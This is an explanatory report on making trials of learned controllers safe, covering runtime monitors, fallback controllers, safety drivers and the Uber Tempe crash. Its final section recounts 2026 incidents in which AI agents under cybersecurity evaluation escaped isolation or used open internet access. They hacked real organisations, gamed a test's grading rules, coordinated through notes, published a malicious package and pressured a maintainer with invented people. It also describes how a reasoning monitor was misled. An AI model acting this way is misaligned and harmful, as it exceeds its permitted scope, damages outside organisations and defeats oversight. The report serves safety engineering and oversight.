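| Behaviour | The team can explain every unplanned stop | One unexplained stop | Unexplained steering or acceleration |
| Emergency brake | Passed every weekly test | A test is overdue | Failed or braked late |
| Conditions | The bus has driven every planned combination | Some are missing | The bus went outside a cap |
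| Risk budget | The next step fits within it | The next step does not fit | None is left |

Under these criteria, the team would measure a margin of 2 metres at 11 km/h for the bus that loses 1 metre of margin per km/h, and would hold it at that speed until they found out why their prediction was wrong. They would also hold the speed after a month without low sun if low sun was one of the planned conditions. The number of clean runs needed to justify a step has to be worked out statistically, and it can be very large for rare failures.

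JARUS offers a definition that is useful in borderline cases: a drone operation is out of control if no contingency procedure could handle the situation, or if the outcome "highly relies on providence". This includes a crash or an unplanned emergency shutdown, even inside the permitted area. By that standard, if a child runs in front of the shuttle and escapes only because she happens to jump back, the trial should stop, even though an operator that counted only collisions would record the trip as a success.

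Very sensitive stopping rules can cause false alarms. Suppose a faulty distance reading falls below 1 metre once in 200 trips, and the bus makes 20 trips a day. The trial would then stop unnecessarily about every ten days, and the staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarm. Before setting the threshold, the team should measure how often these faulty readings occur while a person drives, and improve the sensor or require a second one to agree. It should not lower the threshold during the trial just because the alarms have become annoying.

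It should also be easier to stop a trial than to widen its limits. The safety driver, the control room and the authority should each be able to stop the trial alone, while widening a limit should require the agreement of both the operator and the authority. After a stop, the trial should resume at the last step where the predictions held. If a bus trial was stopped at 14 km/h because of a margin nobody could explain, it might resume at 12 km/h, on the closed road and with the dummies back in place.

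## Monitors, fallback controllers and safety drivers

The shuttle's team can take days to decide where to resume after an unexplained stop, but someone or something has to intervene within a second or two when the shuttle is heading for a pedestrian. *Runtime assurance* automates this intervention. A separate monitor checks the learned controller's actions while it runs and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the machine. This appeals to authorities because it could make a trial acceptable even if nobody knows where the controller fails. But the monitor and the fallback controller also have limits, and whatever made the learned controller fail can disable them too.

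### How a monitor decides

The system repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state. For the shuttle, this includes its speed and the distance to anyone ahead.
2. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the bus at 25 km/h.
3. A monitor checks the action against a safety condition.
4. If the action meets the condition, it goes to the motor and brakes unchanged. If not, either a filter corrects the action or a fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood, takes over.

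The condition for intervening has to be met while there is still time to prevent harm. A bus travelling at 25 km/h three metres from a pedestrian has not hit anyone, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

The *Simplex architecture*, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998, gives a rule for when to switch to a fallback controller. Let R be the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe. The learned controller stays in charge only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is in R. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the machine is still in R. Engineers can apply this rule without understanding the learned controller, but they need to know R, how the machine moves and what state it is in now.

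Some systems return control to the learned controller once the danger has passed, and others never do. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone whose fallback was to cut the motors and open a parachute, which ended the flight.

### The fallback has an envelope too

The shuttle's simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. If the bus travels at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay τ, and the bus then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

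d = vτ + v²/(2a).

At 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres a second, the bus travels 3.5 metres during a 0.5-second delay before braking. Braking at 3 m/s² on a dry road takes another 8 metres, so the bus stops in about 11.5 metres. If a wet road allows only 1.5 m/s², it needs about 19.5 metres.

| Speed | Dry road, 3 m/s² | Wet road, 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.7 m | 4.0 m |
| 16 km/h | 5.5 m | 8.8 m |
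| 25 km/h | 11.5 m | 19.5 m |

Suppose the monitor calculates stopping distances for a dry road, but it has just rained. The monitor triggers the brakes when the bus is 12 metres from a pedestrian, which would stop it half a metre short if the road were dry. Instead, the bus hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The operator could have the monitor always use wet-road stopping distances, but the bus would then brake for people much further away. The operator could also measure the road's grip, or keep the bus in the depot when rain is likely.

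A fallback can also cause harm. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and a bus that stops in the middle of a junction may be in the way of a lorry. In the simulation by Lazarus and colleagues, the fallback parachute affected only the drone's vertical motion. A real parachute would also catch the wind, which could carry the drone out of its permitted airspace.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

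Full braking is a crude response to a small error. A *control barrier function* lets a monitor make smaller corrections earlier. It uses the safety function h, which is positive where the system is safe, and limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin can therefore fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all at zero. If α(h) = γh, with γ constant, then h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

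A filter then picks the permitted action u that is closest to the learned controller's proposal u₀:

minimise |u − u₀|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the shuttle, let D be the distance to a pedestrian who is standing still, and let h = D − vτ − v²/(2a), the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The action u is the bus's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Since D shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate u, the condition becomes

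u ≤ (γh − v)/(τ + v/a).

With γ = 0.5 per second, a bus travelling at 25 km/h on a dry road may not speed up once it is about 25 metres from the pedestrian. It must brake by at least 0.7 m/s² at 21.5 metres and about 2.5 m/s² at 11.5 metres. At 21.5 metres, the filter would leave the learned controller's command to brake at 1 m/s² unchanged, but would replace a command to hold speed with braking at 0.7 m/s², the nearest permitted action.

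The guarantee holds only if the machine can do what the filter requires. On the wet road, the brakes cannot supply 2.5 m/s², so at 11.5 metres no available action meets the condition. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) used such filters to keep a simulated aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a boundary. They acknowledge that capping commands at the machine's limits loses the formal guarantee. Instead, they tuned their controllers to keep commands within reasonable bounds in the simulations.

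Measurement errors also weaken the guarantee. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to fly one spacecraft around another and ran it on small four-rotor drones that mimicked the spacecraft's motion in a caged laboratory. To test the barrier filter, they replaced the network with a controller that steered straight at the other craft. The filter prevented a collision, but with noisy measurements of the drone's position, the craft crossed its 10-metre safety limit (about 15 cm at laboratory scale) before settling near that limit. With the network back in control, the drone also drifted towards the laboratory wall. The barrier filter, which used a model of spacecraft motion, did not prevent this, and a separate filter based on the drone's own motion had to intervene.

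### The flights on the X-62

The X-62 VISTA is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test control software. In September 2024, the Air Force's Test Pilot School flew the jet five times with a filter called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues published the results in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* in March 2026. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

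Guardrails does not look for the nearest permitted action, because the calculations that this would need grow quickly with the number of variables, and its model of the jet has eight. It relies on a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly simulates this turn from the jet's current state and finds H, the smallest margin to any limit along the way, with a check that the jet completes the turn. As long as H is positive, the jet can still escape. The software then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

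u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, where λ = e^(−βH)

The constant β sets how sharply the software intervenes. When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When H falls to zero, λ is 1 and the backup turn takes over completely.

In the 14 tests, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to exceed a load of 4 g. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The pilot also flew straight at a geofence, a boundary on the map, and kept rolling towards it after Guardrails had turned the jet parallel to it. The last tests combined all three kinds of limit, and in one of them the pilot made repeated attempts to break them over ten minutes.

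Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and behind the geofence, but the load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because Guardrails capped only the commanded load, and the jet's actuators responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model predicted. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the software. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and it did not protect against the rapid loss of speed that occurred in some tests.

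A human gave every command that Guardrails corrected. An AI pilot can fly the X-62, but none did in these tests. In principle, the filter works the same way whoever gives the commands, and a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a harder test than a controller that usually stays away from them. But a learned controller could reverse its commands many times a second, which no human pilot can do, and this could cause actuator behaviour that the model leaves out.

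The jet's margin from its limits was also easy to measure, because its instruments report its altitude and position. But the shuttle's monitor has to detect the pedestrian before it can calculate any margin. Singletary heads a company that develops safety filters, so an independent repeat with a learned controller would be especially valuable.

### Late commands and shared sensors

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) looks for faults in a system that had not yet been built, using a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a jet into formation with a crewed aircraft. A barrier filter guards against collisions and keeps the jet inside the test range. A separate monitor returns control to a safety pilot, who can also take over at any time, if the jet exceeds limits on factors such as speed or load.

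For each signal between these parts, the researchers asked what could happen if it was wrong, missing, early or late, or lasted too long or not long enough. They found several ways in which the protection could fail while the network was flying:

- The filter's calculation could take longer than its time slot, or the clocks of different parts could drift apart, so that the correction arrived too late.
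- The network, the filter and the separate monitor all receive the same position reports, so one faulty sensor could mislead all of them.
- One part might send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots.
- Someone might switch the filter back on when the aircraft were already too close together.
- The jet could fly into the turbulent wake of the other aircraft, which the filter knows nothing about.
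- The safety pilot could be distracted, lose sight of the other aircraft or be unwell after a violent manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues proposed a requirement for each problem. For example, the system should reject implausible measurements, warn the pilot when the filter fails and hand over control if the filter's signal disappears. The safety pilot should also compare the instruments with the view from the window. These requirements are at an early stage, and the analysis does not estimate how often the faults would happen. It also assumes that crews will notice if conditions go beyond those the team foresaw, which is a big assumption for a learned controller because its developers may not know which conditions matter.

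The shuttle could have the same faults. At 25 km/h, every extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.7 metres to the stopping distance. If the controller and the monitor use the same camera, low sun could hide a pedestrian from both. The monitor would then calculate a large margin and approve whatever the controller proposed. A laser scanner for the emergency brake would help, because glare affects it differently. But the software also has to act on the scanner's measurements, and a model with a laser scanner still failed Gerstenecker and colleagues' wall test.

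### Needless interventions

A monitor can avoid missing any danger by intervening all the time. When Lazarus and colleagues trained their monitor by trial and error, early versions, which started from random settings, opened the parachute on every simulated flight. They fixed this by first training the monitor on flights where a simple rule opened the parachute at a set distance from the edge of the permitted airspace.

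The researchers trained the drone's monitor with a penalty of 1 for leaving the airspace and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside, opening it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of leaving was greater than α, so an α of 0.1 would make the monitor act at a risk of about 10 per cent. Without a monitor, the drone left its airspace on about a quarter of flights. The trained monitor used a weighted sum of the wind, the drone's speed and its distances from the edge, and gave a better trade-off between missed and needless interventions than a rule based on distance. The researchers chose a weighted sum over a neural network because engineers have to be able to verify the monitor.

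Even a very low rate of false alarms can cause frequent needless stops. Suppose the shuttle's monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly detects a person in 1 check out of 100,000. A 24-minute trip has 14,400 checks, so the shuttle would make a needless emergency stop about once every seven trips. Requiring two detections in a row would prevent many of these stops, but it would delay every necessary stop by 0.1 seconds, and it would not prevent a stop caused by a reflection that lasts a whole second. Needless stops can injure passengers or cause the car behind to hit the shuttle.

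### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the controller's inputs instead of its actions. They measure how far the current camera image is from the training images, often using the network's own internal representation, and raise an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. This approach is appealing for a controller whose limits are unknown because nobody has to describe the danger in advance.

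But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A new poster at a bus stop may trigger the alarm without affecting the controller. The detector may also miss the hole at the sunny bend, because it lies among conditions that the bus has driven in many times. If glare hides a pedestrian, the image may look very much like an empty road in the training data.

The threshold is also difficult to set. If the detector flags 1 per cent of ordinary images and receives ten images a second, it will raise six false alarms a minute. To raise only one per 24-minute trip, it must flag no more than 1 ordinary image in 14,400, and with a threshold that strict it will miss more of the strange images. The developers can measure how many it misses only by using strange images they already have, so they may never test it on the costume that confuses the controller.

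When the detector raises an alarm, the bus still needs a safe response. At dusk or in light rain, it may have several minutes to slow down and return to a stop. But if a person in unfamiliar clothing steps out eight metres ahead, the alarm does not indicate that there is a person in the image. The authority could therefore count the detector as protection against gradual changes, but should give it little credit for protection against sudden ones.

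### The safety driver as a monitor

A safety driver is both monitor and fallback. They watch the road and take over when they think the controller is making a mistake. People are good at recognising strange situations, but they react more slowly than an automatic brake. If an attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds from seeing the danger until the brakes work, the shuttle takes 18.5 metres to stop from 25 km/h on a dry road, compared with 11.5 metres with the 0.5-second delay.

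The driver also has to guess whether the controller is about to brake. If it normally starts braking 12 metres from a pedestrian, a driver who waits to see whether it does will act more than six metres too late. To be safe, they would have to take over near almost every pedestrian, and the team would learn very little about the controller. This is a strong reason to start slowly. At 10 km/h, the driver needs only about 5.5 metres, so they can wait to see whether the controller brakes and still correct it if it doesn't.

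Safety drivers' attention is harder to maintain than their reaction time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, warns in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that safety drivers can develop "automation complacency", meaning that they stop watching a system that usually works. If the controller makes one harmful error every ten hours, a driver may complete a shift without seeing one. Improving the controller makes complacency worse. Hobbs and colleagues advise safety pilots to end the test if they become distracted, but people often don't realise they are distracted, so someone else has to watch the driver.

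### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with one safety driver at the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Herzberg was 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest crosswalk, at a place where, as Streetsblog USA reports, pedestrians had crossed before.

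Bus & Motorcoach News, quoting the NTSB, and the article *Blind Spot* describe the last seconds. The distances below assume a steady speed of 40 miles an hour, about 18 metres a second.

| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian. It kept resetting her track and did not predict that she would enter the car's path. |
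| 1.5 s | 27 m | She was partly in the car's lane. The system treated her as a stationary object and planned to swerve around her. |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | By now the system had identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the swerve. |
| 0.2 s | Under 4 m | An alert told the safety driver that the car had started to slow down. She grabbed the wheel. |

A car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops from this speed in about 23 metres once the brakes take effect. When the system first detected Herzberg, it had more than four times that distance in which to stop. By the time it alerted the driver, nobody could have prevented the collision.

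Uber's developers had disabled the driving system's own emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*. The Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking worked only when a person was driving. Uber told investigators that this function was meant for a human driver and was not compatible with Uber's system, Streetsblog USA reports. Uber's software also waited a second before responding to an emergency, so that the car would not brake for a false alarm. Each choice had a reason, since needless braking is dangerous too, but together they left the safety driver as the only fallback in an emergency, with almost no warning from the system.

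Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device instead of the road. The Nation Thailand quotes the NTSB as finding that the probable cause of the crash was her failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system". The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

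Less than five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. According to Fortune, the self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that managers could check recordings of the drivers but rarely did. These failures matter more to an authority considering the next trial than the behaviour of one driver. The authority cannot guarantee that a driver will pay attention for hours, but it can require a second person, a camera that detects when the driver looks away, and managers who check the recordings.

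Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This may well be true, but the developers already knew about the situation when they revised the software.

#### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It made six recommendations, addressed to Uber, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle administrators and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In two of them, which NHTSA (2020) repeated in its reply, the NTSB asked the regulator to require a safety self-assessment from anyone who tests an experimental driving system on public roads, and to set up a process for evaluating these assessments. The NTSB wanted the evaluation to cover whether the operator monitored its drivers' attention.

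The NTSB recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system, an organised way of finding risks and checking that someone controls them. It closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. In its overview of automated driving, the NTSB says that developers' safety self-assessments are voluntary, that NHTSA does not evaluate them, and that there are no federal risk-management requirements for testing self-driving vehicles.

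NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* adds that some states have introduced their own requirements, while many have not. California's safety case is one such requirement. The NTSB later commented on proposed federal rules for automated commercial vehicles and attached a list of recommendations on automated vehicles that still needed action from the Department of Transportation and others. An operator could therefore still choose a state that requires much less than the NTSB wanted.

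### What an authority should ask to see

Before the shuttle uses its learned controller among pedestrians, the authority should see the protective parts work without that controller. The team can measure stopping distances with a full load, on the route's steepest slope and on wet ground. It can then replace the controller with a script that drives the shuttle at a soft dummy, much as Dunlap and colleagues did with their drones. If the shuttle hits the dummy, the fault lies in the monitor or the brakes.

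The team should also cause faults on purpose, on a closed track:

| Fault | What the authority should see |
|---|---|
| Cover the main camera | The emergency brake detects the dummy with another sensor |
| Freeze the camera image | The monitor recognises that the image is old and stops the bus |
| Delay the monitor's commands by 0.3 s | The bus detects the delay and slows down, because it needs 2 more metres to stop at 25 km/h |
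| Cut the monitor's power | The brakes come on without a command |
| Start the system with a dummy already too close | The bus refuses to move |
| Send a speed in the wrong unit | The monitor rejects it |

A frozen image is a harder test than a covered camera, which produces an obviously wrong black image, because a frozen image can show a plausible empty road.

In a flight test by Hobbs and colleagues, a computer simulation could stand in for the crewed aircraft, so that an error would not cause a collision. The shuttle's team could do the same by adding artificial pedestrians to the sensor data while the real bus drives on an empty track. This would test the monitor's timing and the brakes but not the camera, so the authority should also see tests with physical dummies.

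Testers should also test the safety driver by making the controller fail when the driver doesn't expect it, including near the end of a shift, with a dummy standing ahead of the vehicle. The slowest reactions matter more than the average. If a driver who usually reacts in 1.2 seconds once takes 3, the vehicle needs almost 29 metres to stop from 25 km/h. The permit has to allow for that slow reaction by setting a lower speed or requiring a second protection.

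The authority should also ask for a list of every protective function that the operator has switched off, with the reason and whatever replaces it. For Uber's car, such a list would have shown that the same person was replacing two automatic functions. The shuttle's risk budget assumed that containment fails only once in 1,000 errors. A handful of successful tests would not prove that figure, but a single failure can be enough to show that it is wrong, especially if one cause defeats several protections. At least one demonstration should therefore take place with low sun shining at the controller's camera, the emergency brake's sensors and the driver at the same time.

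## Tests of software agents that reached outside systems

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps by issuing a command to a computer, reading the result and choosing the next command. It is therefore a learned controller that acts on computer networks instead of a vehicle. If the shuttle's team tests the bus on a fenced track, people a street away are safe whatever the controller does, but distance gives no such protection in tests of AI agents. In 2026, several agents under test broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

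### How a network changes the risk

In the shuttle's risk budget, the chance that a person is in the way depends on where the bus drives, so the operator can start in a thinly populated area and move towards the town later. A software agent's exposure depends mostly on whether it has a route to the internet. It can reach nobody outside until it has one, and then it can reach almost any organisation with a system online, so its operator cannot increase exposure gradually in the same way.

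Harm also spreads faster. An operator may run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, all with the same faults, and anything one copy publishes can reach other people's computers within minutes.

The people affected by these tests usually can't tell that a test is under way. A company whose database an agent is copying sees only an attack and doesn't know which operator to call to have it stopped, whereas a pedestrian can see the shuttle and perhaps its safety driver.

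The agents in these cases were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. To measure the most a model can do, testers usually switch off the filters that would block such behaviour in the released product, and rely on the isolated test environment to make up for the lost layer of containment.

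### Agents that broke out of isolation

The most serious case involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. It ran the tests internally, and its account mentions no outside body that approved them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in isolated virtual computers with no internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and believed it was sound.

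During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on the package server, although they were supposed to work separately. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem didn't realise how significant it was. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the server by 8 July and let the evaluations resume. The agents regained internet access the same day.

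On 9 July, an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. From 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

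Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. Hugging Face also went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly identified itself five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

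The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the correct flag. But some had read ExploitGym's published grading rules, which also require the agent to have used the intended method, and they kept looking for a way to satisfy that condition. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

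OpenAI already had a monitor that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, the developers improved this version after they knew what had happened, as with Uber's revised driving software.

### Isolation that was never in place

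After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had commissioned the tests from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the agents didn't need to escape to reach outside systems.

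In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

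Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had a 96 per cent chance of containing none of the six. Even the full review missed a case, because it relied on an AI agent's search and left out some transcripts. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

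In a similar case, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and quoted an unnamed source as saying that it had changed the other company's internal systems. In August, EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) noted that Meta had not confirmed those changes or published a full incident report, so it was unclear how much damage the model had done.

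Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach resulted from internal evaluations, so this was presumably a separate event. Irregular replied that the problem was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' abilities, but it makes the testing look worse, since a simple connection check before the run could have revealed the open route. When several developers use the same contractor, one bad practice by that contractor can affect all their tests.

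### Internet access that the testers intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates advanced models. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* explains that developers give it access to the models under voluntary agreements. In July, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs.

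AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because human attackers have it too. Developers' filters were off. AISI isolated the agents from its own internal systems, and that isolation held, but it did not protect people outside AISI.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave by itself, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left behind.

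In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several came close and that preventing harm in those cases depended on someone being alert.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its evidence came from weaker agents, so the new ones were outside the validity domain of its risk assessment. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible without going outside its scope. As with OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks, an agent that can't succeed within the rules may keep looking for a way around them. But some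 agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### How long it took to notify those affected

| Case | When agents reached outside systems | When the operator found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it had still not reached one organisation by 30 July |
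| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | After the discovery in August |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before it published its account on 4 August |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic, the operator, knew about the incidents. It sent its first notices three days after identifying them, when some of the break-ins were already about three months old. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. To be warned much sooner, they needed someone to monitor the tests, because a rule giving operators 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it would have saved them hardly any time.

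AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The activity had started three days earlier but went undetected because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself.

### Whether the agents knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning often described the real internet as part of the exercise. If that description is right, fixing the connection to the internet would fix most of the problem.

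Anthropic later withdrew this explanation. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to identify them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the model pursued its task recklessly.

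Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It did so far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but the model continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. In a version of the capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 per cent. These models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

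An operator therefore can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to contain an agent, or rely entirely on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran a new monitor of this kind on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A shuttle has the same weakness if its controller and emergency brake share a camera. Anthropic reports that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

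### A test with a fixed list of actions

Dang and Gao (2026), in *Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems*, placed much tighter restrictions on language-model agents for cars. The agents could choose only from a fixed set of actions, such as warning a tired driver, suggesting a break or navigating to a rest area. A separate program with fixed rules checked each proposal, removed forbidden actions and added any warnings the agents had left out. In an experiment without this program, the share of cases that met every safety requirement fell from 85 to 57 per cent.

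For the hardware tests, the researchers connected the system to a real in-car computer and an isolated vehicle network. They barred steering, braking and throttle commands and did not let the agents' application access the network directly. Another barrier let through only commands on an approved list.

In Dang and Gao's 30 test cases, the agents never produced a command that the safety barrier could pass on, so nothing reached the vehicle interface. Twice they correctly asked to change the air temperature, but the barrier stopped both requests because the approved list had no matching command. The barrier worked in all seven cases where it had something to enforce, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 59 to 100 per cent. Dang and Gao had no permitted commands from which to estimate how reliably such commands would arrive, and they do not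 claim that the system is ready for use in vehicles.

Like the nuclear regulators' glovebox, this design limits harm without relying on the agent's judgement. However, the test shows little about what would happen with wider permissions. This would make the design unsuitable for a cybersecurity evaluation, which is meant to show which actions a model comes up with.

Evaluators could still limit the agent's network traffic to a fixed list of approved destinations, using a barrier outside its control, while letting it try any command inside the environment. They would need to examine each approved destination closely. OpenAI had allowed access to its package server for an ordinary reason, and the agents got out through it.

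### What the operators changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations where they use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which might have helped on 8 July.

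For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is quick for a person on call but slow compared with an agent, since Claude's package ran on 15 systems in about an hour. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. By the end of August it had restarted them, along with most of the higher-risk training that it had paused for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

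- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states what is out of bounds as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim that there is no access.
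- A live monitor that knows the permitted scope can end the run.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. These conditions do much of what a permit would, but the developer sets and can change them.

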